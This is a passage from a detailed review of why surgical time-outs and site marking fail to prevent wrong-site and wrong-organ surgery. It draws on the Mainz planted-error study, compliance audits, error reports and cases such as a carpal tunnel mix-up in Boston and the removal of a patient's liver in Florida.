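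Counting the errors that checks catch also leaves out any that they cause. In one case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a nurse wrote an "L" on a patient with skin cancer to indicate the left side, some distance from the tumour. The radiologist took the letter for the target and injected the dye there. Surgeons may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch mistakes later. Because of this risk, Stahel and colleagues insist that the time-out never relieves the lead surgeon of responsibility.

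Comparing near misses with completed errors is more useful than counting them. Panesar and colleagues cite a comparison in which assessments of near misses were significantly more likely than those of completed errors to record that the surgeon had taken part in verification and the whole team in the time-out. We would expect this difference if careful checks work, but people who caught an error may also describe their checks more favorably than people explaining one that they missed.

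### How large is the effect?

The checks probably do reduce wrong-site surgery. Teams have used them to catch errors moments before the incision, and the fall in serious errors at the Veterans hospitals is at least some evidence that they work. No study supports a precise number, but the checks could plausibly halve these operations in a hospital whose staff do them carefully. The average effect is probably smaller, since many teams do them badly and national malpractice figures suggest a modest fall at best.

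The evidence on wrong-procedure surgery is weaker still. Wrong procedures made up only 39 of Pennsylvania's first 427 reports and 14 of the 277 errors at the Veterans hospitals in 2010–2017. The Peoria hospital had none, and Panesar's categories did not include them. None of these researchers measured whether the checks made wrong procedures less common.

Uncertainty about the size of the effect matters less for a check that takes about a minute. If time-outs halve an error rate of one in 10,000, teams must perform 20,000 of them to prevent one wrong operation, which takes about 330 hours of theatre time. The same calculation gives about 74 hours at the highest published error rate and about 3,700 at the lowest. On the present evidence, a hospital could reasonably accept 74 or 330 hours for each wrong operation prevented. At 3,700 hours, the case for time-outs would depend much more on their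 other benefits, such as reminding the team to give antibiotics.

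## Why do time-outs miss errors?

A time-out can fail in three ways. The team may skip it or cut it short, recite it without paying attention, or complete it while somebody who has noticed the error says nothing. If Joan Pardoe's right leg is in the holder and her consent form names the left knee, any of these failures could let the surgeon open the wrong knee. Hospitals need to know which failure they have, because making time-outs compulsory only helps against skipping. (If the consent form itself names the wrong knee, even an attentive team may find that everything matches.)

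### An experiment with planted errors

The most direct evidence comes from a children's surgery department in Mainz, Germany, where two senior surgeons deliberately made false statements during time-outs to see whether anyone would object (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020, *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*).

The department held 1,800 time-outs over 16 months. The researchers used random lists to choose 120 of them, one in 15, for a false statement and to choose which detail would be false. They kept the share low so that staff would not come to expect errors. The anaesthetists, nurses, trainees and students in the room did not know about the study, though the children's parents had agreed to it.

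Time-outs in Mainz follow the WHO format, except that the surgeon reads the child's details from the consent form and asks at the end whether everyone agrees. In the selected cases, the surgeon changed one detail. The surgeon might say "right" instead of "left", or name a different operation on the same part of the body, such as moving an undescended testicle instead of repairing a groin hernia. An observer, usually a senior medical student, recorded whether anyone spoke up.

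| False detail | Times stated | Times challenged | Share challenged (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30 | 23 | 77% (58–90%) |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% (38–88%) |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% (32–84%) |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% (23–77%) |
| Procedure | 16 | 7 | 44% (20–70%) |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% (15–49%) |
| **Total** | **120** | **65** | **54% (45–63%)** |

The researchers had expected teams to catch about 95% of the errors. The teams completed every element of the time-out in all 120 cases, so skipped steps cannot explain the 55 misses.

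The results for each type of error are imprecise. Teams challenged nine of the 15 false statements about the site or side, but the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths. They challenged 26 of the 46 false statements (57%) about the patient, site or procedure, the three details the Universal Protocol requires.

Anaesthetists made 64% of the challenges, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists did best partly because they have their own speaking part and need to know details such as the child's age, weight and allergies. These shares do not measure how many errors each group noticed, because once the anaesthetist objects, nobody else needs to.

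The study took place at one centre, so other teams may do better or worse. The true detection rate may be higher than 54%, because the ethics committee required the surgeon to correct any unchallenged error by the end of the doctors' part of the time-out. A nurse who would have objected a few seconds later counted as having missed it.

The researchers did not ask staff why they had said nothing, so it is unclear how many of the 55 missed errors went unnoticed and how many were noticed but not mentioned. Teams challenged 77% of false genders but only 30% of false ages, although junior staff faced the same senior surgeons in both cases. A false gender is much easier to notice, which suggests that many errors were missed because nobody noticed them. But some staff may also have thought that a child's age was too trivial a reason to interrupt.

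In the Mainz experiment, the surgeon misstated a correct plan. In many real cases, the team reads out the correct side and the surgeon then operates on the other one. The experiment did not test whether anyone would notice that error, so the 54% does not measure the share of wrong-site operations that time-outs prevent.

### Skipped and shortened time-outs

Teams rarely skip the time-out altogether when researchers are watching. When Cullati, Le Du and colleagues observed operations at Geneva's university hospitals in 2010 for *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?*, teams held 79 of 80 time-outs. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* (2020), teams held all 166 time-outs before the first incision.

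Practice elsewhere may be worse. China made surgical safety checks compulsory in major hospitals in 2010, but *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* reports that awareness and use of the time-out there are still relatively low. In *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses*, 38% of respondents had experienced cases in which nobody confirmed the patient's identity in the operating room. That figure covers whole careers, so it does not show how often this happens.

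Cutting the time-out short is much more common. In Geneva, the average time-out lasted 36 seconds and the shortest took four. Cullati and colleagues counted an item as properly checked only if one person said it aloud and another answered aloud. Teams did this for all seven items in 13% of time-outs, and for the surgical site in 37%. The standard was strict, since a nod did not count as an answer. But the staff knew two observers were in the room, so their everyday practice may have been worse. The hospital had introduced the checklist without giving staff a manual.

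Hospital records can hide skipped time-out items. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the boxes that nurses had ticked in the patients' electronic records. The teams held every time-out but said only 47% of the items aloud, while the records showed 95% as complete.

| Time-out item | Said aloud on video | Ticked in the record |
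|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 100% | 100% |
| Surgical site | 76% | 100% |
| Critical events the surgeon expects | 69% | 91% |
| Critical events the anaesthetist expects | 22% | 89% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Sterile field | 0% | 89% |
| Patient's position | 0% | 96% |

Some of the unspoken items may still have been correct. Staff sometimes discussed the patient's position before anaesthesia, for example, but the researchers counted only what people said at the correct time. The site may also seem too obvious to mention in many gynaecological operations, because the name of the procedure identifies the organ. For Pardoe's operation, however, saying "knee arthroscopy" without the side would leave out the most important detail.

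In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observers at another Swiss hospital watched 72 time-outs. The teams confirmed the patient's identity in all of them, and the type of surgery and marked site in 71. Incomplete time-outs are therefore avoidable, but the Mainz results show that a complete time-out can still miss errors.

Error reports also suggest that skipped time-outs are only part of the problem. *Wrong-Site Orthopedic Operations on the Extremities* (Clarke, 2015) analysed 83 such errors from nine years of Pennsylvania reports, including 34 on the hand. Of the 17 hand reports that mentioned a time-out, the team had not held one in two cases, and the surgeon had started before or during it in three. In the other 12, the team had held the time-out before the operation began. Six of these 12 reports recorded that the team had stated the correct site and the surgeon then cut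 somewhere else.

In 15 cases, someone injected local anaesthetic into the wrong knee at the start of the operation. At least six of these injections came before the final time-out and one came during it, so the time-out was too late to prevent them, as it is with many wrong-side nerve blocks.

### Automatic responding

People who answer the same question many times may start to answer from habit, without checking. Time-outs encourage this automatic responding because the correct answer is nearly always "yes". If one time-out in 1,000 contained an error, a nurse who attended 500 a year would encounter an error about once every two years and would be right to agree in the other 999 time-outs.

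The wording of a question can make this worse. In one of Clarke's cases, a patient had already confirmed the correct knee when a staff member asked, "Left knee, correct?" The patient replied, "Right." The team put a tourniquet on the right leg and the doctor injected the right knee, though the consent form named the left. The patient may only have meant "yes". Asking "Which knee are we operating on?" would have required the patient to name a side. For similar reasons, Clarke recommends that the surgeon state the procedure and site during the time-out instead of agreeing with someone else's statement.

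Habit may also lead a surgeon to start the wrong procedure. In nine of the 34 hand cases, the surgeon began a carpal tunnel release when the patient needed a trigger finger release. A carpal tunnel release cuts a ligament at the base of the palm to relieve pressure on a nerve, while a trigger finger release frees a finger that sticks when it bends. Clarke suggests that automatic behaviour and distraction may be causes. This is plausible for two operations on the same hand, but it is an untested inference from short written reports.

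Two other findings fit the idea that attention drops when a check seems routine or pointless. In Geneva, teams answered at least six of the seven items aloud in 29% of the riskier operations but only 15% of the minor ones. Muensterer and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of children's surgeons regularly used a checklist but only 55% thought a time-out improved safety.

Distraction has a similar effect. In Copenhagen, six people were typically in the room during the time-out, and one of them was doing something else, such as opening instruments or putting on gloves. In Geneva, the whole team stopped work in only one of the 79 time-outs. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* found at least one person actively distracted in only 10.2% of cases. The studies defined attention differently, so the gap does not prove that one hospital was more careful.

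Distraction between the time-out and the incision can also contribute to errors. After completed time-outs in Pennsylvania, one surgeon had to wait for an antibiotic, and another consulted office records before taking hold of the wrong finger.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice information that fits what one already believes and to overlook information that contradicts it. In an operating theatre, the way staff have set up the room can create the belief. If Pardoe's right leg is in the holder, clean and draped, a nurse who reads out "left knee" may not notice the conflict, because the team expects a knee operation and sees a knee ready for surgery.

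Clarke inferred that confirmation bias may have contributed to 16 of the Pennsylvania errors, 13 of them on the knee. In each case, staff had set up the patient misleadingly, for example by putting a tourniquet on the wrong leg. Four of the reports recorded a proper time-out after the incorrect set-up, and three of those also recorded that the team had stated the correct site.

One patient needed a trigger thumb release on the left hand, but an assistant positioned the hand for a carpal tunnel release. The circulating nurse called the time-out and correctly named the thumb operation, but the surgeon then made a two-centimetre cut for a carpal tunnel release. In another case, a doctor lifted the wrong leg, a nurse cleaned and draped it, and nobody noticed the mistake during the time-out.

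These reports show that a team can miss a misleading set-up during a spoken check. They are weaker evidence that the set-up caused the miss, because a team that wasn't listening would have produced the same report. Asking people to concentrate harder might help with inattention, but someone already concentrating on the wrong knee needs a reason to doubt that it is the correct one.

### Noticing and staying silent

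Silence is the hardest of these failures to measure because only the person who kept quiet knows about it, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys and from patterns in who speaks.

*Anatomy of a Surgical Error*, from AORN, the US association of operating room nurses, describes a 2010 survey of more than 6,500 nurses and nurse managers. A safety tool such as a checklist had alerted 85% of them to a problem at some point. Of those nurses, 58% had been in situations where they felt unsafe to speak up or could not get others to listen. That figure is too high to dismiss, but it combines nurses who stayed silent with nurses who spoke up and were ignored. The survey was also not limited to operating rooms, and its lead researcher worked for a company that sells training.

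In Mainz, trainees and students made only 7% of the challenges. Muensterer and colleagues attribute this to hierarchy and cite a simulation in which senior anaesthetic trainees were more likely than junior ones to challenge their consultant. Knowledge could also explain part of both results. A medical student who has never met the child may not know the correct side, and a more experienced trainee can be surer that the consultant is wrong.

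Patients can also stay silent. One Pennsylvania surgeon operated on a patient's left big toe instead of the right little toe. The patient later said they had wondered why the surgeon marked the big toe but hadn't asked. In another case, everyone in the room took part in the time-out and confirmed the details, but the surgeon then cut into the ring finger instead of the middle finger. The assistant asked about the "X" on the middle finger only after the incision, and may have just noticed it or may have hesitated to speak.

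People do sometimes speak up. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, teams stopped ten of 166 time-outs (6%) because of a safety concern. That is far higher than any estimate of the rate of wrong-site surgery, so most of these concerns were probably about something else.

### The causes hospitals report

Hospitals' own investigations mention all of these problems, but they do not show how common each one is. For the 127 wrong surgeries of 2024, the Joint Commission lists 1,520 contributing factors, or about 12 for each event. The most common were:

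- staff not following policies and procedures (12%);
- a missing or incomplete time-out (10%);
- no shared understanding across the team (10%);
- fixation on a task, or preoccupation, that made people less aware of what was happening around them (9%).

These figures are shares of the 1,520 factors, not of the wrong surgeries. The time-out's 10% is about 152 factors, which is more than the number of events, so investigators must have listed the time-out more than once for some events. The share of events in which it failed could be anything up to 100%.

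In its report on 26 wrong-site surgeries in 2022, the Utah Department of Health and Human Services grouped the hospitals' explanations by the step that went wrong. Five fell under verification, two under site marking, five under the time-out, three under distraction and nine under "other". One hospital described inattention during the time-out and a poor culture of accountability. At another, a procedure in the next room distracted the surgeon. A third reported that the surgeon had a memory slip at the start of the operation and cut the wrong eye muscle.

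The department concludes that following set guidelines could prevent many of these errors. That is reasonable for the time-outs that staff did badly, but a surgeon can follow every guideline and still have a memory slip. Saying that staff did not follow the policy also doesn't explain why they didn't. A nurse may have forgotten the time-out, a surgeon may have refused to wait for it, or a team may have found the policy impossible to follow on a busy day.

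### A carpal tunnel release in Boston

Several of these failures combined in a 2008 case at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the hand surgeon David Ring performed a carpal tunnel release on a 65-year-old woman who had agreed to a trigger finger release. Ring and colleagues published a detailed account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010.

The error began before Ring reached the hospital, according to WHYY's *Anatomy of a medical mistake*, a public radio account. Ring had six operations that day: three larger procedures, two carpal tunnel releases and, last, the trigger finger release. Ring mentally simplified the list to three larger operations and three carpal tunnel releases.

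Ring knew the correct plan later that day. The woman spoke only Spanish and no interpreter was available, so Ring, who speaks Spanish, examined her finger and discussed consent with her. A nurse marked her left arm at the wrist instead of the finger, as hospital policy then allowed.

The day then fell behind schedule. Staff moved the trigger finger operation to another room because other surgeons were running late, so the nurse who had assessed that patient was no longer on the team. While Ring was waiting, a nurse asked for help with the first carpal tunnel patient, who had been terrified of the anaesthetic injection and was crying and hyperventilating after her operation. Ring calmed her down and left determined to make the next operation "the best carpal tunnel release ever", as Ring told AORN.

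The new room had no tourniquet, so the circulating nurse had to leave to find one and fell behind with other tasks. Washing the woman's arm and hand removed the mark. Ring talked to her in Spanish, and the nurse mistook this conversation for the time-out. Ring then performed the carpal tunnel release, and the nursing team changed shifts partway through.

Ring was doing the paperwork about 15 minutes after finishing when he realised he had performed the wrong operation. He told the staff, apologised to the woman and, with her agreement, performed the correct operation the same day. Her only lasting physical harm was an unnecessary cut in her palm, but she lost confidence in Ring and went elsewhere for further care. The hospital waived its charges and later paid a settlement.

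WHYY and AORN both report that the team never held a time-out, but Ring writes in *About My Error* that one took place before staff cleaned and draped the arm. All three accounts agree that the language barrier excluded the nurse. She didn't understand the conversation, so she could not have caught the mistake even if Ring had named the wrong operation in it.

A proper time-out would have had a good chance of preventing this error, because the consent form was correct and the woman was awake. But Ring was already expecting a carpal tunnel release, so a time-out might still have failed. In two of Pennsylvania's nine similar cases, the team correctly stated the trigger finger operation during the time-out, but the surgeon still began a carpal tunnel release.

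AORN's *Surgeon's Account of Botched Surgery Offers Lessons for Avoiding Errors* quotes Ring from the journal article: "I no longer see these protocols as a burden." At the hospital, the surgeon now marks the site, and the whole team takes part in a time-out just before the incision.

### Why more listeners may not help much

The chance that at least one of six people in the room will catch an error depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that when one person misses an error, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

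Suppose a hospital has two checks and each misses 40% of errors, the same share of false sites that the Mainz teams missed. The probability that both miss an error is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the probability that the second check misses an error that the first has already missed. If the checks are independent, this is still 40%, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16% of errors. If the second person repeats the first person's answer, the last term is 100%, and the two checks together miss 40% of errors, the same as the first check alone.

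Two people can miss the same error even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and each person misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each person misses 70%. Each person then misses 40% of all errors. Both miss 1% of the obvious errors (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the subtle ones (0.7 × 0.7), which averages 25%. If every error were equally hard to spot, both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

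People listening to one speaker are far from independent. If Pardoe's surgeon wrongly says "right knee", the nurse, the anaesthetist and the technician all hear the same words while looking at the same prepared leg. Anyone who has not read the consent form or spoken to Pardoe has nothing to compare the surgeon's words with, so their agreement adds no information. When nobody objects, each person's silence may reassure the others that the surgeon is right. In Geneva, when one person stated an item, the others mostly just listened.

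In the Mainz experiment, the extra listeners may have added little. If four people had been listening and had missed errors independently, each would have had to miss about 82% of the errors for the team to miss 46% (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.45). The experiment cannot show whether most of them were very poor at catching errors, or were better than that individually but tended to miss the same ones.

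One way to make the checks more independent is to have each person use a different source. The Utah report describes a version from Minnesota that does this:

| Team member | What they state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Circulating nurse | Patient's name, procedure and side | Consent form |
| Anaesthetist | Patient's name and a short version of the procedure | Anaesthesia record, for the name |
| Scrub nurse or technician | The procedure they have set up for, and that they can see the mark | Their own preparation and the patient's skin |
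| Surgeon | Patient's name, full procedure and site | Memory |

In Boston, Minnesota's version of the time-out would have required Ring to name the operation from memory, and "carpal tunnel release" would have conflicted with the consent form the nurse had just read out. If a technician had set up for a ligament reconstruction on Pardoe's knee, the technician's statement would have revealed it. The Utah report gives no figures on whether Minnesota's version catches more errors. The sources used in that version are also less independent than they look, because the consent form, the anaesthesia record and the technician's preparation may all depend on the same booking.

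## What if the documents or the surgeon's plan are wrong?

A team can do every check properly and still operate on the wrong knee if the consent form, the mark and the surgeon's plan all come from the same mistaken clinic note.

Adding more documents does not help if they are all copied from the same note. Suppose one clinic note in 1,000 names the wrong side, and staff copy each note accurately into the booking, the consent form and the theatre list before someone marks the skin to match. The records then agree for every patient, even when the note is wrong, so comparing them leaves the chance that Joan Pardoe's note is wrong at one in 1,000. Only evidence that does not depend on the note, such as a scan, a fresh examination or Pardoe's own account, can change that figure.

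The checks also do not test whether the surgeon chose the right treatment. If Pardoe's pain comes from her hip, operating on her left knee is a mistake, but she consented to that operation, so it is not wrong-site surgery.

### Errors that begin before admission

According to Stahel and colleagues, 20% to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures stem from errors made before the patient reaches the hospital. They cite no study for this range, so it is best read as an informed estimate. Their examples are a doctor dictating the wrong side, a mislabelled X-ray, and a mix-up between patients with similar or identical names.

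Panesar and colleagues list incorrect consent and incorrect marking among the prominent root causes of wrong-site surgery. Sometimes the consent form names the wrong side.

A consent form can also name the wrong operation on the correct side. Pardoe is less likely to notice this than a wrong side, because she knows which knee hurts but may not know the difference between "meniscectomy", the trimming she agreed to, and "ligament reconstruction".

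A site mark can be wrong even when the surgeon makes it personally. In September 2019 a urologist in Tampa, Florida, was due to treat varicose veins around a man's left testicle but marked and operated on the right one, according to Snopes' *Yes, a Florida Doctor Performed Surgery on the Wrong Testicle*. The state medical board fined the urologist $2,500. There are good reasons to have the surgeon make the mark, but a surgeon who is mistaken about the site will then see a mark that matches the mistake during the time-out.

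X-rays and scans are often the best second source because they are taken from the body, not copied from the letter, but they still depend on correct labels. If a radiographer puts an "R" on the X-ray of Pardoe's left knee, or someone displays her scan reversed, the image may appear to confirm a mistaken note or contradict a correct one. The location of Pardoe's pain would help show which knee needs surgery. But a patient with a small kidney tumour may have no symptoms, so the scan may be the only evidence of which kidney to remove.

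Swapped pathology samples are even harder to detect. Suppose two women have breast biopsies on the same morning and someone puts each woman's label on the other's sample. The laboratory examines both samples correctly but reports cancer in the wrong woman. Her surgeon recommends an operation, she agrees to it, and her documents, her mark and her answers all match. The woman who has cancer is told she is well. No check at the theatre door could find this error. Someone would have to notice earlier that the result did not fit the scan or the examination, or compare the DNA in the sample with the patient's.

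### The Colorado records

In their 2009 editorial, Stahel and colleagues mentioned unpublished data that linked many wrong-patient procedures to doctors outside surgery, such as family practitioners. Stahel, Sabel and colleagues published the full analysis in 2010 as *Wrong-Site and Wrong-Patient Procedures in the Universal Protocol Era*. They searched 27,370 incidents that doctors had reported to a Colorado malpractice insurer between January 2002 and June 2008, and found 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures. Of these, 38 wrong-site and five wrong-patient procedures caused significant harm, and one patient died after a wrong-site procedure.

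Wrong-patient and wrong-site procedures had different causes. The researchers traced all of the wrong-patient procedures to errors in communication and 56% to errors in diagnosis. They attributed 85% of the wrong-site procedures to errors in judgement and 72% to the lack of a time-out. A case could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

The figure for diagnosis is the most informative of the four. In 14 of the 25 wrong-patient cases, something had gone wrong in the diagnosis, which a time-out is not designed to check. The 100% for communication is less informative, since it is hard to treat the wrong person without somebody failing to pass on or confirm the patient's identity. "Judgement" is also a broad category that could cover almost any decision a surgeon later regrets.

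The 72% is weaker evidence for time-outs than it seems. The records begin two and a half years before the Universal Protocol took effect, so some of these teams left out a step that was not yet standard. A time-out also might not have caught the error. If the consent form was wrong as well, the team might have read it aloud and carried on.

### Repairing the paperwork at eight sites

In 2009 the Joint Commission's Center for Transforming Healthcare began a project to find weaknesses at every stage between booking and incision. Five hospitals and three outpatient surgery centres took part, ranging from a surgery centre in California with five operating rooms to Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia, with 57. *Reducing the Risks of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Health Research & Educational Trust and Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, 2014) describes the results.

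Wrong-site operations are too rare to count usefully at eight sites, so staff counted "risks". A risk could be a missing consent form, an unapproved abbreviation, a mark in the wrong kind of ink or a time-out that some of the team ignored. The sites found 29 causes of these risks, though not every site had all of them.

The share of cases with at least one risk in the preparation area fell from 52% before the changes to 19% afterwards, and cases with more than one risk fell by 72%, according to *Want zero surgeries on the wrong site*, a trade article on the project's June 2011 press conference. The table shows the reduction at each stage and results from organisations that later used a toolkit based on the project.

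| Stage | Typical problem | Fall in cases with a risk, original eight sites | Fall at later sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Bookings taken by phone with nothing in writing | 46% | 45% |
| Preparation area | Documents missing or in conflict | 63% | 30% |
| Operating room | Distraction during the time-out | 51% | 55% |

The project's leaders called the later results similar, but the improvement in the preparation area was half as large. The original sites had volunteered and received expert help, so the later figures are probably a better guide to what an ordinary hospital could expect.

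Many of the fixes were simple. Seven Hills Surgery Center in Nevada began sending the exact wording of each booking back to the surgeon's office, where a scheduler had to check, sign and return it. Holy Spirit Hospital in Pennsylvania stopped accepting phone bookings without a written document. Rhode Island Hospital now warns the surgeon's office 48 hours before an operation if the papers are incomplete or disagree, and cancels the operation if they are not in order 24 hours before. Finding a conflict two days early gives a nurse time to ring the office and wait for an answer, rather than having to resolve it ten minutes before the incision with a full theatre waiting.

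Small scheduling errors can be common. AnMed Health in South Carolina performed about 10,000 operations a year, or roughly 40 each working day, and its staff found about 15 scheduling defects a day. After AnMed trained surgeons' offices to book electronically, fewer than 1% of electronic bookings had a defect. Seven Hills saw no clear numerical improvement in scheduling itself, but its staff credited the new booking process with greatly reducing defects at later stages.

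How many wrong operations all this prevented is hard to estimate. A case could count as risky because of a crossed-out word that might never lead to an incision in the wrong knee, so halving the number of risky cases need not halve the number of wrong-site operations. The project also had no comparison sites. Rhode Island Hospital offers the most direct evidence, with at least three wrong-site operations between 2007 and 2009 and none from late November 2009 up to the 2014 report. That is promising for a hospital performing about 24,400 operations a year. But the hospital also rewrote its time-out, spent $4 million on video cameras and closed its operating rooms for a day to train 1,200 people, so nobody can isolate the effect of the paperwork rule.

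Like the time-out, most of these fixes can catch errors in copying the surgeon's instruction but not errors in the instruction itself. If the surgeon dictated "right" for Pardoe's left knee, a scheduler who checks the booking against the surgeon's note will confirm the wrong side.

### When the error comes after the time-out

Even when the documents and the surgeon's plan are correct, the surgeon can lose track of the anatomy during the operation. In an extreme recent case, William Bryan, a 70-year-old man from Alabama, went to a hospital in Miramar Beach, Florida, in August 2024 with pain in his left side. A scan suggested an enlarged spleen. Bryan declined surgery for three days, then agreed to have the spleen removed by keyhole surgery. On 21 August the surgeon, Thomas Shaknovsky, removed his liver instead, and Bryan died on the operating table.

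Isai's New York Times report, *Surgeon who removed the wrong organ from patient charged with his death*, bases its account of the operation on the state health department's order suspending Shaknovsky's licence. Shaknovsky switched to open surgery because Bryan's swollen colon blocked the view, then fired a surgical stapler across a blood vessel. Bryan bled heavily and his heart stopped. Shaknovsky kept cutting while the abdomen was full of blood, and removed the liver, believing it was the spleen. The two organs lie on opposite sides of the abdomen and differ in colour and texture.

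Shaknovsky described the same minutes in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) quoted in The Independent's *Florida surgeon accused of removing wrong organ from patient 'forever traumatized'* (2026). He said that the abdomen was like a blocked, overflowing sink, that he had spent 20 minutes feeling for the source of the bleeding, and that he had been too upset to tell the organs apart. He told the health department that an aneurysm in the spleen had burst, but the autopsy found the spleen intact and no sign of a burst aneurysm.

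News reports do not mention whether the team held a time-out, but even in a perfect one they would have found nothing wrong, because Bryan was the correct patient and had agreed to have his spleen removed. According to the health department, the staff worried beforehand that Shaknovsky lacked the skill to do the operation safely. The Universal Protocol's time-out does not cover the surgeon's skill. The WHO checklist comes closer, because the surgeon has to describe the critical steps and the expected blood loss, but a nurse would need unusual courage to question the surgeon's competence at that point.

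The records made afterwards did not reveal the error either. Shaknovsky told a staff member to label the organ "spleen", and the staff member did so knowing it was a liver, according to Law&Crime's *Surgeon who 'fired a stapling device blindly' into patient*. His operative report describes a fragile, deformed spleen and never uses the word "liver", according to Court TV's *Florida doctor charged with manslaughter after allegedly removing wrong organ*. The surgical plan, specimen label and operative report therefore agreed with each other, but the autopsy contradicted them because the pathologist examined the body.

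A grand jury indicted Shaknovsky in April 2026 for second-degree manslaughter, which carries up to 15 years in prison. By early May he had pleaded not guilty. Bryan's widow has also sued him, the health system and four nurses for negligence, according to *Florida surgeon hit with lawsuit after fatal liver removal* (Becker's ASC). The health department had previously sanctioned Shaknovsky over a 2023 operation in which he removed part of a man's pancreas instead of an adrenal gland.

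Bryan's case was unusually violent, but other surgeons have also mistaken one organ for another. In 2007 a surgeon in Margate, Florida, removed a healthy kidney from an 83-year-old man who needed his gallbladder out. The patient's unusual anatomy and scars from earlier operations made the gallbladder hard to see, according to AORN's *Fla. Doc Fined $5,000 for Wrong-Organ Surgical Error*. *Hong Kong surgeon misidentified organs in fatal blunder, hospital probe finds* (Mok, 2026) reports that an inquiry into an 85-year-old woman's death blamed biased diagnosis, poor monitoring and delayed intervention as well as the surgical error. In July 2026 a Maine couple won $17 million after a surgeon wrongly removed the woman's bladder during routine surgery on a benign ovarian cyst, according to *Skowhegan couple awarded $17M after surgeon wrongly removed woman's bladder* (Kaufman, 2026).

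A check against this kind of error has to come later, just before the surgeon does something irreversible. Stahel and colleagues give the example of gallbladder surgery, where an X-ray of the bile ducts during the operation can help the surgeon avoid clipping the wrong duct. Holy Spirit Hospital uses a simpler check for hand surgery, with a stop each time the surgeon moves to another finger. Either check would be hard to do during a haemorrhage, when the surgeon can see little and has little time to pause.

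### The patient as a second source

Pardoe can help with errors in the paperwork because she knows which knee hurts without reading anything. Her evidence is valuable even if she sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose again that one clinic note in 1,000 names the wrong side, and that patients who answer an open question name the wrong side 2% of the time, whatever the note says. (Both figures are invented.) If Pardoe's answer matches the note, the chance that the note is wrong falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 49,000:

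$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.02}{(0.001 \times 0.02) + (0.999 \times 0.98)} \approx \frac{1}{49{,}000}$$

If Pardoe's answer conflicts with the note, the note is still probably correct, because patients in this example make far more mistakes than notes do. The chance that the note is wrong is only about one in 21, but that is almost 50 times the risk before she spoke, and it justifies stopping to look at the scan and examine the knee. A nurse who has heard many confused answers could easily learn to trust the form and reassure the patient instead.

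The calculation depends on Pardoe answering from her own knowledge. If the nurse reads out "right knee" first, or Pardoe has just studied a form that names the right knee, she may defer to the hospital. Her answer is also more reliable for the side than for the procedure, since she learned the name of the operation from the surgeon.

Stahel and colleagues consider it ideal for the patient to be awake for the time-out itself. Surgeons at the project's outpatient centre in Peoria, Illinois, came close to this for cataract operations. They confirmed the eye with the patient in the operating room, then wrote their initials above it before draping. At La Veta Surgical Center in California, some surgeons wanted patients to take part in the time-out, but the centre held it just before the incision, when the patient was already under the drapes. Pardoe will be asleep by the time-out, so her last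 useful chance to take part in the checks is before anyone gives her a sedative, because a drowsy patient may agree with whatever she hears.

A patient who does not share a language with the staff can tell them which knee hurts only through an interpreter. In the Boston hand operation, the patient could talk to her surgeon in Spanish but not to the nurse, so the nurse, who was best placed to challenge the surgeon, could not use what the patient knew. A relative can interpret if nobody else is available, but may answer from memory instead of passing on the question.

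Young children and people with dementia often need someone to answer for them. A parent who has watched a child's eye turn inwards for months is a good independent source, but a care worker who met the patient that morning and brought the referral letter is not, because their answer comes from the same paperwork. The nurse should ask both which side it is and how the person knows. During the eight-site project, surgeons at a hospital elsewhere in the United States operated on a young child's wrong eye, and staff at the Peoria centre remembered that case when they tightened their own checks.

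Patients cannot know some facts about their own condition. A woman with a damaged disc can describe the pain in her back and leg, but she cannot feel which of two neighbouring discs is causing it. If a nurse asks which one, she can only repeat what the surgeon told her or what she read on the consent form. The same is true of a man whose cancer showed up only in a biopsy. In these cases the independent evidence has to come from the scan, the examination or a second look at the sample, and someone has to check it again before the operation.

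## Where does site marking fail?

A site mark records the decision about where to operate while the patient can still confirm it, so that the team can refer to it when the patient no longer can. Clarke (2014), in *Quarterly Update on Wrong-Site Surgery*, describes pointing to the mark during the time-out as a substitute for the patient's spoken confirmation. Making the mark may also refresh the surgeon's memory of the plan.

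A missing mark can expose an error before the time-out begins. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Safety Stories* (2018), a surgeon looking through the theatre window saw no mark on the limb an assistant was cleaning, went in to check and found it was the wrong limb.

That surgeon had to notice that something was missing, which is harder than noticing something that is there. If an assistant prepares Pardoe's right knee, the team sees clean, unmarked skin, which looks normal. The CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal claims, describes ten wrong-side operations in which a surgeon or trainee had correctly identified the site, typically by marking it, but the team then prepared the opposite limb. Relias Media's *6 tips to avoid wrong-site surgery* describes a case in which a patient marked the broken right hip and the team paused as required, but the surgeon cut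 into the left hip. A mark gives little protection unless somebody has to find it before the incision and the team treats unmarked skin as a reason to stop.

### Marks that mislead or disappear

Crosses are ambiguous, as the 2003 guidance on the Universal Protocol warned, but they were the most common type of mark (27.7%) in an Indian survey, *Multicentric study of practice of surgical site marking*. Initials can also mislead. Stahel and colleagues recommend that surgeons add their initials to the mark unless those initials are "N.O.", which could be read as "no".

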